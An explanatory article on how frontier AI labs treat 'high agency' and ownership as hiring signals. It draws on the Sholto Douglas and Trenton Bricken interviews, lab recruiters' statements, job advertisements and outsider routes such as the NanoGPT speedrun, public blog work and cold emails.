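# High agency as a hiring signal at frontier AI labs

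## What Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken said about being hired

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many people at these labs say they look for "high agency" when hiring, which is the disposition to notice what could be done and do it without waiting for instruction or permission. A related idea, ownership, means taking responsibility for an outcome from start to finish, including parts that are formally someone else's job. The two overlap, but a person can have one without the other, for example by starting ten projects unasked and finishing none, or by pushing an assigned project through every obstacle but never picking a project of their own.

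The best-known account of high agency as a way into a lab comes from Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview with two researchers, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think* (March 2024). About half an hour of the three-hour interview covers their careers. At the time, Douglas worked at Google on Gemini, its family of large AI models, and Bricken worked at Anthropic on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find out what happens inside a neural network. Each had been in the field for about a year and a half. Douglas had no graduate degree, and Bricken had changed direction partway through graduate school.

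### Where the phrase comes from

People usually trace the phrase "high agency", which began outside AI, to a January 2016 podcast episode, *Eric Weinstein on Challenging “Reality,” Working with Peter Thiel* (Ferriss, 2016). Weinstein had a doctorate in mathematical physics and was managing director of the investment firm Thiel Capital. Tim Ferriss asked him what he meant by the term, and The Portal Wiki's *High Agency*, a page on a fan-run site, has the full exchange. Weinstein's test is how you react when someone tells you something is impossible. Either the conversation ends there, or you begin "a second dialogue in your mind" about how to get around whoever said no. His examples were getting past a nightclub bouncer and starting a business with terrible credit and no experience.

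George Mack, a writer, took up the idea in a widely shared thread in 2018 and a long essay in March 2025. The essay *High Agency to Wise Agency* instead traces the recent fashion to LessWrong, a web forum for applied rationality, where agency means the ability to take the actions that your own beliefs indicate would achieve your goals. Weinstein had in mind finding a way past a gatekeeper, whereas the LessWrong definition concerns the gap between what people believe would work and what they actually do. The way lab researchers talk about agency draws partly on both ideas, and probably nobody can settle which came first.

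Psychologists were studying similar traits long before either. Katharine Greenaway (2025), in *‘High agency’*, lists perceived control, mastery and efficacy among their names for these traits. By April 2026 the phrase was common enough for the critic Sophie Haigney to attack it in the New York Times. In the podcast episode *Agency, Agency, Agency* she objected that people promote agency for its own sake, without a system of values. The business writer Greg Satell (2026), in *Silicon Valley Pundits Are Obsessed With The Concept Of “High Agency”*, points out that Elizabeth Holmes and Sam Bankman-Fried also fit Weinstein's definition. Both objections bear on hiring, because a person can fully meet the definition and still have poor judgement or no particular skill.

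### Douglas's route to Google

Douglas studied robotics as an undergraduate. He wanted to do graduate research in robotics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, but the programmes he wanted turned him down, so he went to work at McKinsey, the management consultancy. He recalls opening his cover letter by saying he wanted to learn what people do at work so that he could understand how to automate it. He credits the job with some of his later attitude. He found that things in large organisations often fail to happen because nobody quite cares enough, and that a person who takes direct responsibility and refuses to take no for an answer can change a surprising amount.

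He did his research outside office hours, working on his own experiments and code from 10pm to 2am "basically every night" and for at least six to eight hours on each day of the weekend. Taken literally, that is at least 40 hours a week. He also read obsessively across language, vision and robotics, and he thinks this breadth let him see patterns that a doctoral student in one subfield would have missed.

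The projects began as robotics work. Then Douglas read an essay in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues for the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that AI systems gain new abilities largely by growing bigger and training on more data. He concluded that the way to solve robotics was to scale up large multimodal models, which take in images and other inputs as well as text. Few individuals can pay for the hardware this requires, but Douglas got access through a Google programme that grants outside researchers time on TPUs, the company's own AI chips.

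Douglas asked questions online about how to run a large model efficiently across many chips, which is a hard engineering problem. James Bradbury, then at Google, saw the questions. By Douglas's account, Bradbury had thought he already knew everyone in the world who was asking such things, and he wanted to know who this was. After looking through the questions and the robotics work on Douglas's blog, Bradbury wrote to suggest a chat and ask whether Douglas would like to explore working with his team.

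As Douglas later came to understand it, Bradbury and (he thinks) their manager, Brennan, were running an experiment. They would pair "someone with extremely high enthusiasm and agency" with some of the best engineers Bradbury knew.

The pairing with mentors was half of the design. Douglas names Reiner Pope, Anselm Levskaya and Bradbury among the people who taught him, and he calls his first two or three months formative. They showed him how hardware limits which algorithms are practical, and how the choice of algorithm determines what the hardware must do. Few people are comfortable with both, but Douglas became one of them, and Google's chip designers came to consult him about the algorithms their hardware might have to run in three years. He cites this mentoring as a separate reason for his impact, alongside agency, so an equally driven newcomer whom nobody taught might have done much less.

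Patel asked whether the team had tried the experiment again. Douglas gave the example of Enrique, his closest collaborator, who had moved from Google's search division. Enrique did not go to university, and Douglas calls him "definitely a stronger engineer than I am". This is good evidence that an employer can misjudge someone who lacks a credential. It is weaker evidence for hiring unknown outsiders, because Enrique already worked at Google, where colleagues could look at his record. The two successes also don't establish a success rate, because Douglas did not say how many people the team had tried this with or whether it had ever gone badly.

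### Bricken's route to Anthropic

Bricken describes himself as "quite agentic" and headstrong. At Duke he disliked some of the prerequisites and wanted to study four or five subjects at once, so he used a rule that let students design their own major. His graduate school admitted him to work on machine learning for protein design. In his first year there, he cancelled a rotation, a short lab placement that new science doctoral students usually use to find a supervisor, and wrote a computational neuroscience paper without an adviser. The paper related the cerebellum, a brain region best known for controlling movement, to attention, the operation that lets a language model draw on earlier parts of a text. He was 22, and he acknowledges that a financial and family safety net made such risks easier to take.

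Bricken's next project concerned sparsity in neural networks. A network is sparse when only a few of its neurons are active at any moment, which makes it easier to tell what each one is doing. At a conference, Bricken joined a conversation and happened to mention the project to a group that included Tristan Hume of Anthropic, which was then working on a closely related method. Bricken later sent Hume drafts of the paper, and Hume liked them. Anthropic took Bricken on as Hume's resident (a residency is a paid, fixed-term place for people without the usual research background) and later gave him a permanent job. Over the same period, Bricken was a visiting researcher at Berkeley with Bruno Olshausen, a pioneer of sparse coding, the technique Anthropic's interpretability team went on to use.

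Bricken calls all this "very serendipitous", and his story is less purely about agency than Douglas's. By the time he met Hume, he had been doing, for his own reasons, almost exactly the research that the interpretability group needed. The group had only five people when he joined. An equally bold graduate student working on a different subject would probably not have been hired.

Both men brought up luck without prompting. Bricken thought he would have applied to Anthropic eventually, but at least a year later than he did. Patel was sceptical, and remarked that people tend to attribute their own careers to chance while treating other people's success as inevitable. Douglas replied with the idea of "shots on goal". He said that going to conferences makes a lucky break more likely, and that his own independent projects were an attempt to "manufacture luck" by making something good enough for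 someone to notice. More attempts do seem to improve the odds, though the odds may still be poor for any one person.

### What agency looks like on the job

Bricken describes agency at work mostly as not letting problems stop him. If his code fails because of a fault elsewhere in the code base, he fixes the fault, or at least patches it well enough to get a result. He has seen colleagues in the same position ask for help and wait, and he doesn't think that is a good enough excuse. The habit matters in his kind of research because progress depends on running experiments and learning from them quickly. When he arrived, the team had plenty of ideas and needed someone to test them carefully and fast. He considers his biggest contribution to be the way he did this, which was to run an experiment, form a hunch about why it was failing, look inside the model to see what it had learned, and try something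 else.

Douglas says that thousands of engineers at Google, probably tens of thousands, are about as good at software as he is, and that many might well beat him on a well-defined task. He attributes his impact to his choice of problems. He looks for important ones that have stayed unsolved for structural reasons, typically because one team can't proceed until another team does something it doesn't want to do. He then takes ownership of the whole problem, even though much of the work formally belongs to other people.

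Douglas says that none of his impact came from going off and solving things alone. He starts in a direction, persuades others that it is the right one, and helps them past whatever is blocking them. He also consults Google's specialists in chips, optimisation and training methods. When he believes something needs to happen, he argues for it at "escalating levels of criticality" until someone fixes it.

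Douglas also benefited from his connections. He sometimes programmed alongside Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, and he says close friendships with people in the company's leadership helped him a lot. He tries not to abuse that access and prefers to make his case through the proper channels. But an engineer with the same temperament and no such friends would presumably have found the same obstacles harder to overcome. Douglas also says he is lucky to be at a stage of life when he can work every hour of the week, and he defends colleagues who put their families first and keep vital systems running with little thanks.

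### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Douglas made two statements, about twenty minutes apart, that are easy to confuse. The first was about what makes people effective in general, and came before the conversation turned to hiring. Patel had described a complaint he hears from managers, who check on an employee after a week or a month and learn that the task needs lawyers, then check again later and find that the employee still hasn't gotten any. Douglas said that the opposite habit, pursuing a thing "to the end of the earth", is "arguably the most important quality in almost anything".

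Later, Patel said that outsiders picture an efficient, mechanical process behind a company's jobs page, and he asked Douglas what the people hiring really want. Douglas named "agency and putting yourself out there" and "the ability to do something at a world-class level". His examples, Andy Jones and Simon Boehm, had both published technical work of a very high standard.

The later remark most naturally means that a candidate needs both drive and skill. It doesn't support the conclusion that drive makes up for ordinary skill, which someone could draw from the earlier remark alone. Douglas did not say how much drive would compensate for a lack of skill, or the reverse.

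His comparison with other Google engineers suggests how agency can distinguish the best employees and still be only part of what gets an applicant hired. Google had already selected those engineers for technical skill. Skill varies less within such a group than outside it, so differences in agency will explain more of the differences in what people achieve. Among everyone who would like a job at a frontier lab, skill varies enormously, and no employer can ignore it.

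It also matters that Douglas linked agency with "putting yourself out there", because employers can't observe a disposition directly. A hiring signal is something they can observe about a candidate and treat as evidence of how well that person will work. Bradbury could see the questions and the blog, and Hume could read the drafts. In both cases the material showed both initiative and competence, so we can't tell from either story which of the two persuaded them.

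Initiative did not replace the ordinary tests. Bricken said he "still had to go through the whole hiring process", including standard interviews, and Douglas said that everyone does. Patel thought this foolish, arguing that a company should trust the judgement of people with excellent taste. Douglas defended the interviews as a check on bias, and said that a company should design them to test the right things. Bricken also defended them, saying that some people seem wonderful and then turn out to be unable to code. He added that interviews give limited information, and that Anthropic takes references "really seriously".

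Towards the end of the discussion, Douglas also called "caring an unbelievable amount" one of the most important things. People talk like this in long, friendly conversations, so his superlatives shouldn't be read as a ranking. The two-part answer is the closest he came to stating a hiring criterion.

### What changed in the 2025 interview

Patel interviewed them again in May 2025, after Douglas had moved to Anthropic to work on reinforcement learning. The second interview, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, ends with advice for students. Much of the advice is recognisably the same, though neither man used the word "agency" in that part.

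Bricken said he had tried to convince a talented friend, who was interested in AI but had gone into biology, that switching was possible. He said nobody needs "permission from some abstract entity" to get involved, apply and contribute. He urged people to ignore the sunk cost of an earlier specialism, and noted that colleagues at Anthropic had come from totally different fields. He also described those colleagues as "innately smart, talented, driven", which makes his encouragement more conditional than it first sounds. He recommended getting into the field through MATS (a training programme for AI safety researchers) or Anthropic's own fellowship, or simply applying.

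Douglas was more specific than he had been the year before about what to build. He recommended performance engineering, which means making a model run as fast as possible on a given chip, as one of the best ways to demonstrate raw ability. He thought anyone who wrote an extremely efficient implementation of a transformer, the standard design for language models, would have "a pretty high likelihood" of a job offer, because there are few people whom a lab can trust to "completely own end-to-end the performance of a model". That requirement combines ownership with technical skill. In an interview that October, *Sonnet 4.5 & the AI Plateau Myth* (Turck, 2025), he made a related case that a great blog post can sometimes matter more than a PhD.

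The other new element in 2025 was AI. Douglas told students that they were about to gain far more leverage, and asked what they would do with ten engineers at their beck and call. As software does more of the work, choosing a worthwhile problem becomes a larger share of what is left for the person, which would seem to favour the trait he had praised in 2024. He still advised them to get technical depth and to study biology, computer science and physics.

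## What other lab researchers and recruiters say they look for

Douglas wanted both initiative and world-class skill, but he was one engineer giving his own view. People who run recruiting, research and products at the three best-known labs have since said publicly what they want from new hires. OpenAI's staff talk about agency the most. Some Anthropic job advertisements use the phrase "high agency", but it isn't on one prominent manager's list of what to look for. Google DeepMind's hiring material focuses on technical skill.

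### What OpenAI's recruiters and executives name

In July 2025, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela gave an online talk, OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier*, to more than 11,000 people. He had been the company's head of recruiting for about five weeks. He was mostly passing on a summary his recruiters had written, so the traits he listed reflect more than one person's taste.

He said the overarching theme is that OpenAI looks for "doers who do things", and then described seven traits. The company wants owners, who have solved whole problems "with agency and autonomy" and are comfortable when the situation is messy and changing. It wants builders, who can get something working from nothing, and curious people, who challenge the status quo and keep learning. It wants people with a real motive for coming, which he said matters more than whether they are already AI experts. It wants excellence, by which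 he meant a repeated record of significant achievements on very hard problems, technical or not. The last two traits were low ego and teamwork, which he said mattered a great deal to him personally.

Quiñonero Candela said partway through that the traits were "not in order", so ownership's place at the top doesn't indicate a ranking. Agency is formally half of one of the seven items, but the theme of "doers" covers the whole list. Elsewhere in the talk he explained that theme as a culture with "no sitting around asking for permission", which is nearly the definition of high agency. For example, he would mention an important problem he had no time for, and a few days later meet someone in the corridor who had started working on it.

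OpenAI's advice sheet *How to Stand Out to OpenAI Recruiters*, published soon afterwards, separates two ideas that he had combined. To show ownership, candidates should describe times when they took full accountability for an outcome, drove a solution across several teams or went beyond their formal responsibilities. To show agency, they should describe decisions they made autonomously and answers they sought out on their own. This definition of agency is narrower than Douglas's or Weinstein's. A junior engineer could meet it while working only on assigned tasks, by settling small questions without checking each one with a manager. The sheet puts taking on unassigned work mostly under ownership, so a candidate who prepares only stories about independence would cover just one of the two qualities the recruiters want.

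Two of the company's executives had answered the same question a few weeks earlier on the OpenAI Podcast. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said curiosity was the "number one thing" he looked for and the best predictor of success he had found on the product side. He reasoned that nobody knows what will turn out to be valuable or risky in a new technology until they have studied it closely. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, named agency and adaptability. He described agency as seeing a problem no one else is fixing and diving in to fix it. Turley then agreed that "the agency thing is real".

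Shibu (2025) slightly overstated Chen's view in *OpenAI Executives Look For These 3 Key Traits in New Hires*, reporting that he considered agency and adaptability more important than a PhD in AI. Chen said that OpenAI puts "increasingly less" weight on a PhD, because people can pick up the field fairly quickly, and that agency is "one important thing", but he did not directly compare agency with a PhD. His own career may have shaped this view, since he joined OpenAI in 2018 as a resident without much formal training in AI. A lab that stops requiring a PhD can still expect applicants to know much of what a PhD teaches.

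### Low ego at Anthropic, specific skills at Google DeepMind

*The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for* (Burleigh, 2026) reports what Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said at a Fortune conference in June 2026. Cherny wants generalists who understand design, product or data science as well as engineering. He also wants people with low ego, and empiricists who will throw out an idea they think is brilliant when a customer tells them it is wrong.

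Cherny seems to take some agency for granted, though it isn't on the list. He said people should feel safe "shipping an idea that might turn out to be bad", which they can do only if they already come up with ideas and act on them. His criteria are about how people behave after an idea fails.

Anthropic comes closer to naming the trait on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. It calls itself a "high-trust, low-ego organization" and tells employees that if something urgently needs doing, the right person to do it "is probably you!" It also expects everyone to take "personal ownership" of the mission's success. These are values for existing employees, and Anthropic doesn't present them as ranked hiring criteria. Its advice to applicants is mostly about ability. The company cares about "what you can do, not where you learned to do it", and about half its technical staff had no earlier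 experience in machine learning.

Vlad Feinberg is an area lead at Google DeepMind for pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He published the post *How to Land a Job at a Frontier Lab* in May 2026 and discussed it the following month in The Peterman Pod's *Google DeepMind Pre-Training Lead*. The qualities he named are intent, mathematical maturity and grit. Grit resembles the persistence Douglas praised, though a person can persist at work someone else chose.

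Feinberg advises candidates to learn a specific skill that the labs are short of. His main example is writing kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. He sees "voracious demand" for this skill at every frontier lab. He also expects candidates to know the basic research on scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more computing power. When the interviewer asked which signals matter most, he said evidence that the candidate has created something useful to other people.

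Feinberg backed this up by offering an interview to anyone who could work in the New York office and completed two tasks. They had to write out by hand the exercises in *The Scaling Book*, which cover the everyday arithmetic of sizing large models, and send him a video of themselves doing it. They also had to complete an exercise in building a transformer. The first response came within about a week, and by the time of the podcast he was interviewing a couple of people. The offer rewards drive in following a long set of instructions, but it would not identify someone who had found an important problem that Feinberg hadn't thought of.

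Feinberg's own career fits Douglas's model only loosely. He had been trying to publish as many papers as he could, and he moved into language models because his manager, Rohan Anil, encouraged the team to get involved. He then did the unglamorous engineering, and he credits that early work with leading to his present position. He responded well to a good suggestion, which is valuable in an employee but different from acting on his own initiative.

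Feinberg thinks the labs want much the same skills, and he said that people at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly agreed with his post. He called this "a little bit of evidence", which seems about right.

### What the job advertisements ask for

Talks and podcasts are partly publicity, so a job advertisement is a better guide to what a particular team will screen for. However, companies reuse wording across advertisements.

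In December 2026, OpenAI was recruiting for the team that trains the models behind Codex, its coding agent. The advertisement, *Research Engineer, Codex*, calls the job "a high-agency role", but its description of a suitable applicant begins with strong technical fundamentals, followed by hands-on experience with language models or related systems. Further down, it lists the ability to turn a vague problem with a model's behaviour into a concrete experiment, which takes both initiative and training.

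Two other OpenAI advertisements from the same year, *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* and *Researcher, Agent Post-Training, API and Power Users*, contain almost the same sentence about a high-agency role. The sentence looks like a template, so its three appearances shouldn't count as three separate judgements. Advertisements for other OpenAI teams vary. For the Deep Research team, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* puts a self-starter who "takes initiative and ownership of ideas" at the top. For the team that shapes the models' personality, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Personal AGI, Personality and Model Behavior* starts its list of desired qualities with a deep understanding of machine learning and includes neither agency nor ownership in it.

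Anthropic's teams also differ from one another. *Research Engineer, Universes*, an advertisement for a job building the simulated settings in which models train, lists "operate with high agency" second, between caring about outcomes and research taste. A newer advertisement, *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations*, lists "a bias toward picking up slack" only among its preferred qualifications. Its minimum qualifications include strong Python programming, experience with reliable infrastructure and clear communication.

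Google DeepMind's job postings are the most conventional. *Research Engineer, Gemini Personalization Research, DeepMind* (2026) requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, plus five years of building evaluation frameworks. Neither its minimum nor its preferred qualifications mention agency. *Research Engineer, Gemini Data* lists a master's degree or a PhD, which suggests that credentials still count. *Research Engineer, GenMedia* comes closest to describing agency, as it seeks people who "thrive in ambiguity" and will help with whatever moves a prototype forward.

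Some of this difference is probably due to how Google writes job advertisements, which tend to list degrees and years of experience and leave little room for temperament. The Google team that hired Douglas valued his agency, whatever its formal criteria were. Still, little in the DeepMind advertisements suggests that initiative could replace the required experience.

### Why a lab would want the trait

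The speakers give two reasons. One is that the goals keep changing. Quiñonero Candela said OpenAI can't predict which products it will be shipping in the long term because the models keep getting more capable, which makes it hard to know even how many people each team will need. He said there is no blueprint for building the technology or releasing it responsibly, "so you need crazy adaptability and agency".

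The other reason is speed. Turley attributed OpenAI's frequent releases to its many people who can get things done and to a lack of red tape. The podcast includes an account of how ChatGPT became a product through a hackathon, where someone from the supercomputing team offered to make an iPhone app and a researcher wrote some of the code behind the service. But ChatGPT is also the company's greatest success, and nobody on the podcast counted the self-started projects that failed.

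OpenAI may hire for agency because managers are too busy to supervise, but this is an inference. Chen warned that new hires won't get a list of thing one, thing two and thing three to do that day, and Quiñonero Candela's corridor story starts with a problem he had no time for. Neither man gave scarce supervision as the reason for hiring this way. The task list may also be missing because no manager could write it. Feinberg contrasts software projects, where an engineer can plan most of the steps in advance and complete them one by one, with research, where any step may fail and each result changes what is worth trying next. Even a manager with plenty of time couldn't plan research very far ahead.

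A newer argument, already implicit in Douglas's 2025 advice to students, is that AI agents leave people to choose the problems. In a WIRED report, *Are You ‘Agentic’ Enough for the AI Era?*, Zeff (2026) quotes an extreme version from Akshay Kothari, a co-founder of the software company Notion, who expects that eventually "the only thing left for humans is agency". After interviewing founders, researchers and investors, Zeff disagreed with a Harper's essay which concluded that being "agentic" has more to do with constantly chasing attention online than with productivity.

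Notion isn't a frontier lab, and the lab employees make more limited claims. Quiñonero Candela described developers who run many coding agents at once, divide the project into stages and ask the model to explain its choices, much as an engineering manager would. He expected people to remain important for judging whether the work is worth doing and whether it has flaws. Turley said the bottleneck in working with AI is asking the right questions, and gave this as a reason to hire for curiosity. Feinberg argued in 2026 that a human will always have to answer for how an organisation uses its resources, because "you can't hand off blame to AI". He compared this to law, where a model may be able to cite the precedents but can't represent a client, since no one can disbar it.

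None of the three said that his lab selects for agency because agents now write the code. It is reasonable to infer this, but the argument supports selecting for good judgement at least as strongly as for initiative. A person with ten agents, endless energy and a poor sense of what matters will produce a lot of useless work. Feinberg calls that sense research taste, the ability to estimate how likely an approach is to succeed before trying it. He says it takes a while to learn and is the kind of skill people pick up in a PhD, which is in some tension with Chen's relaxed attitude to doctorates.

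People's advantage in choosing what to investigate may not last, either. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* advertises jobs on a team that aims to automate AI research. The duties include designing tests of models' research judgement and ability to generate hypotheses. If the team succeeds, models will do some of the choosing too. Feinberg's point about blame would still hold, because it doesn't depend on people being better at choosing.

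### Where agency ranks, and how it fits with low ego

Chen comes closest to ranking agency first, since he named it before any other trait, and the Deep Research advertisement does much the same with "self-starter". Turley puts curiosity above agency. Quiñonero Candela and Anthropic's Universes team include it among several traits. Cherny, Feinberg and most of the DeepMind advertisements leave it out.

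The word "agency" is used mainly at OpenAI, with some use at Anthropic. The preference looks nearly universal if "grit", "picking up slack" and "thrive in ambiguity" also count, but the idea then covers most qualities of a good employee. Under either definition, candidates still have to meet the technical requirements.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the labs where people talk most about initiative, also ask for low ego, which can conflict with initiative. Weinstein's high-agency person looks for a way around a "no", while Cherny's empiricist responds to a customer's "no" by concluding, "I'm probably wrong."

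Quiñonero Candela avoids most of the conflict between low ego and high agency by treating ego as a matter of rank. After he interviewed at OpenAI, the recruiter told him that people had appreciated his humility, because he was willing to take a job many levels below others he could have had. His ideal team player will "jump out of their swim lane" and do something useful that isn't on their task list. If low ego means caring little about status, and agency means starting work unprompted, one person can easily have both. In an advertisement for alignment research engineers, Anthropic similarly asks for people who pick up slack outside their job description and prefer collaborative projects to extensive solo efforts. Low ego may even increase agency, since someone who doesn't mind being wrong in public will probably try more things.

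The harder case is when colleagues object, or when the requirement to get permission exists for a reason. Turley praised the lack of red tape but said he thinks it is very important in a couple of areas. An employee who acts without asking has to know which areas those are, and a new employee may not. Anthropic tells its staff to be thoughtful about their actions and avoid harm, right beside the line about urgent work. It is less clear how an interviewer would test for that restraint, because a candidate's best stories about agency are likely to be the ones where ignoring an obstacle turned out well.

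Candidates also have to decide how much credit to claim. OpenAI's recruiters want to hear what a person contributed individually. Burleigh's report on Cherny also quotes Khozema Shipchandler, chief executive of the communications company Twilio, who regards saying "I" too often in an interview as a warning sign. Twilio isn't an AI lab, but a lab interviewer who values low ego might well react the same way to an applicant who is only trying to prove agency.

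## How an outsider's initiative becomes a job offer

For an outsider with no research record, getting an interview is often the hardest part of getting hired. Labs can't observe agency directly, so they rely mostly on public code, papers, blog posts or benchmark results that no employer asked for.

The best-known cases follow roughly the same steps. The outsider chooses a problem that people at the labs already care about and produces a result they can check. An employee notices it and becomes an advocate for interviewing the candidate. Interviews and references come next. The process can fail at any step, and excellent work on a subject that interests nobody at a lab will probably never find an advocate.

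Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers can't see ability, but a degree is still evidence of it if less able people find degrees harder to earn. Public work is likewise informative only if weaker candidates find it harder to produce. A project that takes 200 tedious hours and no skill would show little besides persistence.

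Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 candidates are strong, and that 60 of the strong candidates and 27 of the other 900 can produce an impressive project. About 69% of the impressive projects then come from strong candidates. A busy researcher who reads only those 87 projects and picks from the people who made them will choose a strong candidate far more often than one who picks at random from all 1,000, where the rate is 10%.

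### Keller Jordan and the NanoGPT speedrun

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a good example in a January 2026 thread. Keller Jordan, now also at OpenAI, began by finding a way to improve on a published paper. He took the idea to one of the paper's authors, who became his mentor.

This was a clever way to approach a stranger, because an author already cares about the subject of their paper and can quickly tell whether a proposed improvement makes sense. Jordan also gained someone who could later describe what he was like to work with, which an employer can't learn from a piece of code.

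His next project was even easier to judge. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. In May 2024 this took 45 minutes. By March 2026 it took less than 90 seconds, after 77 records by 36 contributors. Anyone with the hardware can check a record by rerunning it, so an entry's credibility doesn't depend on who submitted it.

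Jordan's most important contribution was Muon, a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training). The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, later adopted it. Some records are weaker evidence. One came mostly from switching to a newly released software library, which cut the time considerably but required much less originality.

Jordan showed initiative at each stage. He also had a mentor, chose problems with measurable answers and invented something that experts wanted to use. Brown's account is useful as advice because it includes these other factors, but they also make it hard to credit agency alone.

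### Other ways of getting noticed

Andy Jones and Simon Boehm, Douglas's two examples of people who did world-class public work, both chose problems that one person could tackle. Jones's 2021 paper, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied how the strength of game-playing AI grows with computing power. Large experiments were far too expensive for an individual, so he used the board game Hex, which can be made easier by shrinking the board. He found that a program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well using about a fifteenth as much computation during play. As Douglas understands it, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to hire Jones as soon as the paper came out.

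Boehm wrote a guide to making GPUs multiply matrices quickly, the operation that takes up most of a language model's computing time. He started with a simple, slow program and improved it step by step until it ran at roughly 94% of the speed of Nvidia's software. The guide showed that he could do the work and explain it, and other engineers still use it as a reference. Anthropic later hired him for its performance team. Writing fast GPU code is the scarce skill that Feinberg recommends learning.

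The story of Chris Olah, who has no university degree and later co-founded Anthropic, includes a cold email. He was also writing unusually clear public explanations of neural networks early in his career, so a recipient could judge him on more than the email.

*This high school dropout now makes six figures at OpenAI* (Fore, 2026) describes how Gabriel Petersson left high school at 17 to co-found a start-up in Sweden and later moved to the United States. To get a job at Midjourney, an AI image company, he spent a week of 16-hour days building a website for it and sent a video explaining the code. Midjourney hired him in 2023. OpenAI had rejected an early application from him, but a friend introduced him to its research team, and he got a job there in December 2024.

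By the time OpenAI hired Petersson, he had several years of start-up experience, a job at a respected AI company and a friend who could make the introduction, although people often tell his story as one about credentials not mattering. His custom website got him into Midjourney and only indirectly helped him get into OpenAI.

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave advice on cold emails in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He is likely to answer an email if it takes him less than a minute, but sets a high bar for those that take longer. He therefore wants short emails that put the sender's most impressive achievements near the top. A meaningful contribution to an open-source library often interests him more than membership of a particular lab. A good question can also show competence, such as one that proposes a sensible extension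 to a paper, much as Jordan did at the start.

Nanda also suggests writing to someone less famous. The first author of a paper, or a person who joined a team six months ago, is more likely to have time than the team's leader and can often give a newcomer good advice.

Like Douglas with his "shots on goal", Nanda believes people can create more chances for luck. He calls this increasing your "luck surface area", which means knowing people and sometimes saying yes to things. He gives the example of joining DeepMind as an individual researcher and taking over the team a few months later, when its leader unexpectedly stepped down. He attributes his success mostly to luck, including having entered a tiny field just before it grew.

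Some employers outside the frontier labs also hire through informal routes. In Interconnects' *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs*, Nathan Lambert of Ai2, a non-profit research institute, says he found two recent hires this way. One had a blog and a good reputation online, and the other sent an excellent cold email with relevant blog posts and a record of open-source work. Lambert deliberately leaves his email address out of his hiring notice so applicants have to find it. This is a very easy test of initiative, and he must have learned far more from the blog posts.

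### Why a trusted reference counts for so much

Public work shows what a person made, but it shows less about how much help they had, how long it took, or what they do when a project goes wrong. Someone who has worked with them can answer those questions.

MATS Research, which runs the training programme that Bricken recommended, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety in late 2025. It concluded that the strongest hiring signal was having worked directly with someone whose judgement the employer trusts, which counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little because, as one complaint went, every professor says their students are brilliant.

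The interviews also suggest that labs look for recruits who need little supervision because senior researchers can supervise only a few people well. The labs only hint at this in public. Limited supervision gives them a practical reason both to want agency and to distrust a candidate's own account of it.

Even a trial period may not be long enough for a mentor to reliably identify truly independent researchers. Some organisations told MATS that three months was often too short to distinguish them from people who work well under close supervision. An interviewer is therefore unlikely to be able to tell in an hour.

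MATS describes the study as a synthesis of impressions, and its sample covered think tanks, funders and government bodies as well as labs. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion, since its fellowships provide this sort of reference. Still, the finding fits the individual cases well, since Bricken had a reference in Hume, Jordan in the person whose paper he improved, and Petersson in his friend.

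### What the interviews test

An advocate usually gets a candidate only as far as the interviews, and some candidates get that far without an advocate. In November 2023 Anthropic could not find enough performance engineers. Tristan Hume, the researcher who had taken on Bricken, asked people on Twitter to email the company. The team could not interview all the promising candidates who replied, so Hume spent two weeks designing a take-home test.

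In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes a test that gave candidates four hours to speed up a program running on a simulated AI chip. He wanted the task to resemble the job without requiring specialised knowledge, and to be long enough that even the best candidates wouldn't finish. More than 1,000 candidates have completed some version, and dozens now work at Anthropic. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, with little on their résumés to recommend them.

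These candidates are an important exception to the usual pattern, because they had to answer an advertisement and do well on a task that Anthropic set. The task measured skill and some persistence, but the candidates had no opportunity to find a problem of their own.

Anthropic also gives every candidate a culture interview. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one applicant was asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Interviewers also ask about a moral dilemma the candidate has faced. They work from suggested questions rather than a full script, which may be why applicants remember the questions differently. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* reports that failing this round more or less ends an application.

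The culture round could reveal something about how a candidate uses initiative, since a moral quandary often involves deciding whether to defy someone. But it seems mainly meant to test commitment to the company's mission. A very driven person who cares mostly about money might do badly if they answer honestly.

Candidates can also pay to prepare. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reports that some spend thousands of dollars on private coaching or mock interviews with engineers from top AI companies. The Decoder gives an average of $4,600 among those who buy coaching, a figure that also seems to come from Bloomberg. The average doesn't measure what share of applicants pay for coaching. Aline Lerner, founder of the coaching company Interviewing.io, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if it raises your salary by $200,000. She sells the service, but her arithmetic is right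 if the coaching works.

Coaching weakens interviews as a signal when it teaches people to sound better without making them better at the job. Rehearsing a story about the time you ignored an obstacle helps mostly in the interview, while practising the relevant engineering also helps in the job.

### Where the signal is getting weaker

Jordan could improve on a paper only because its authors had published it. Lambert calls the industry "so closed" today, and says people inside a closed lab can almost never do visible work. MATS found that building safety research into commercial AI systems can't be studied at all outside frontier labs. Outsiders can still work with open models and published papers, but they have a harder time knowing which problems the labs care about.

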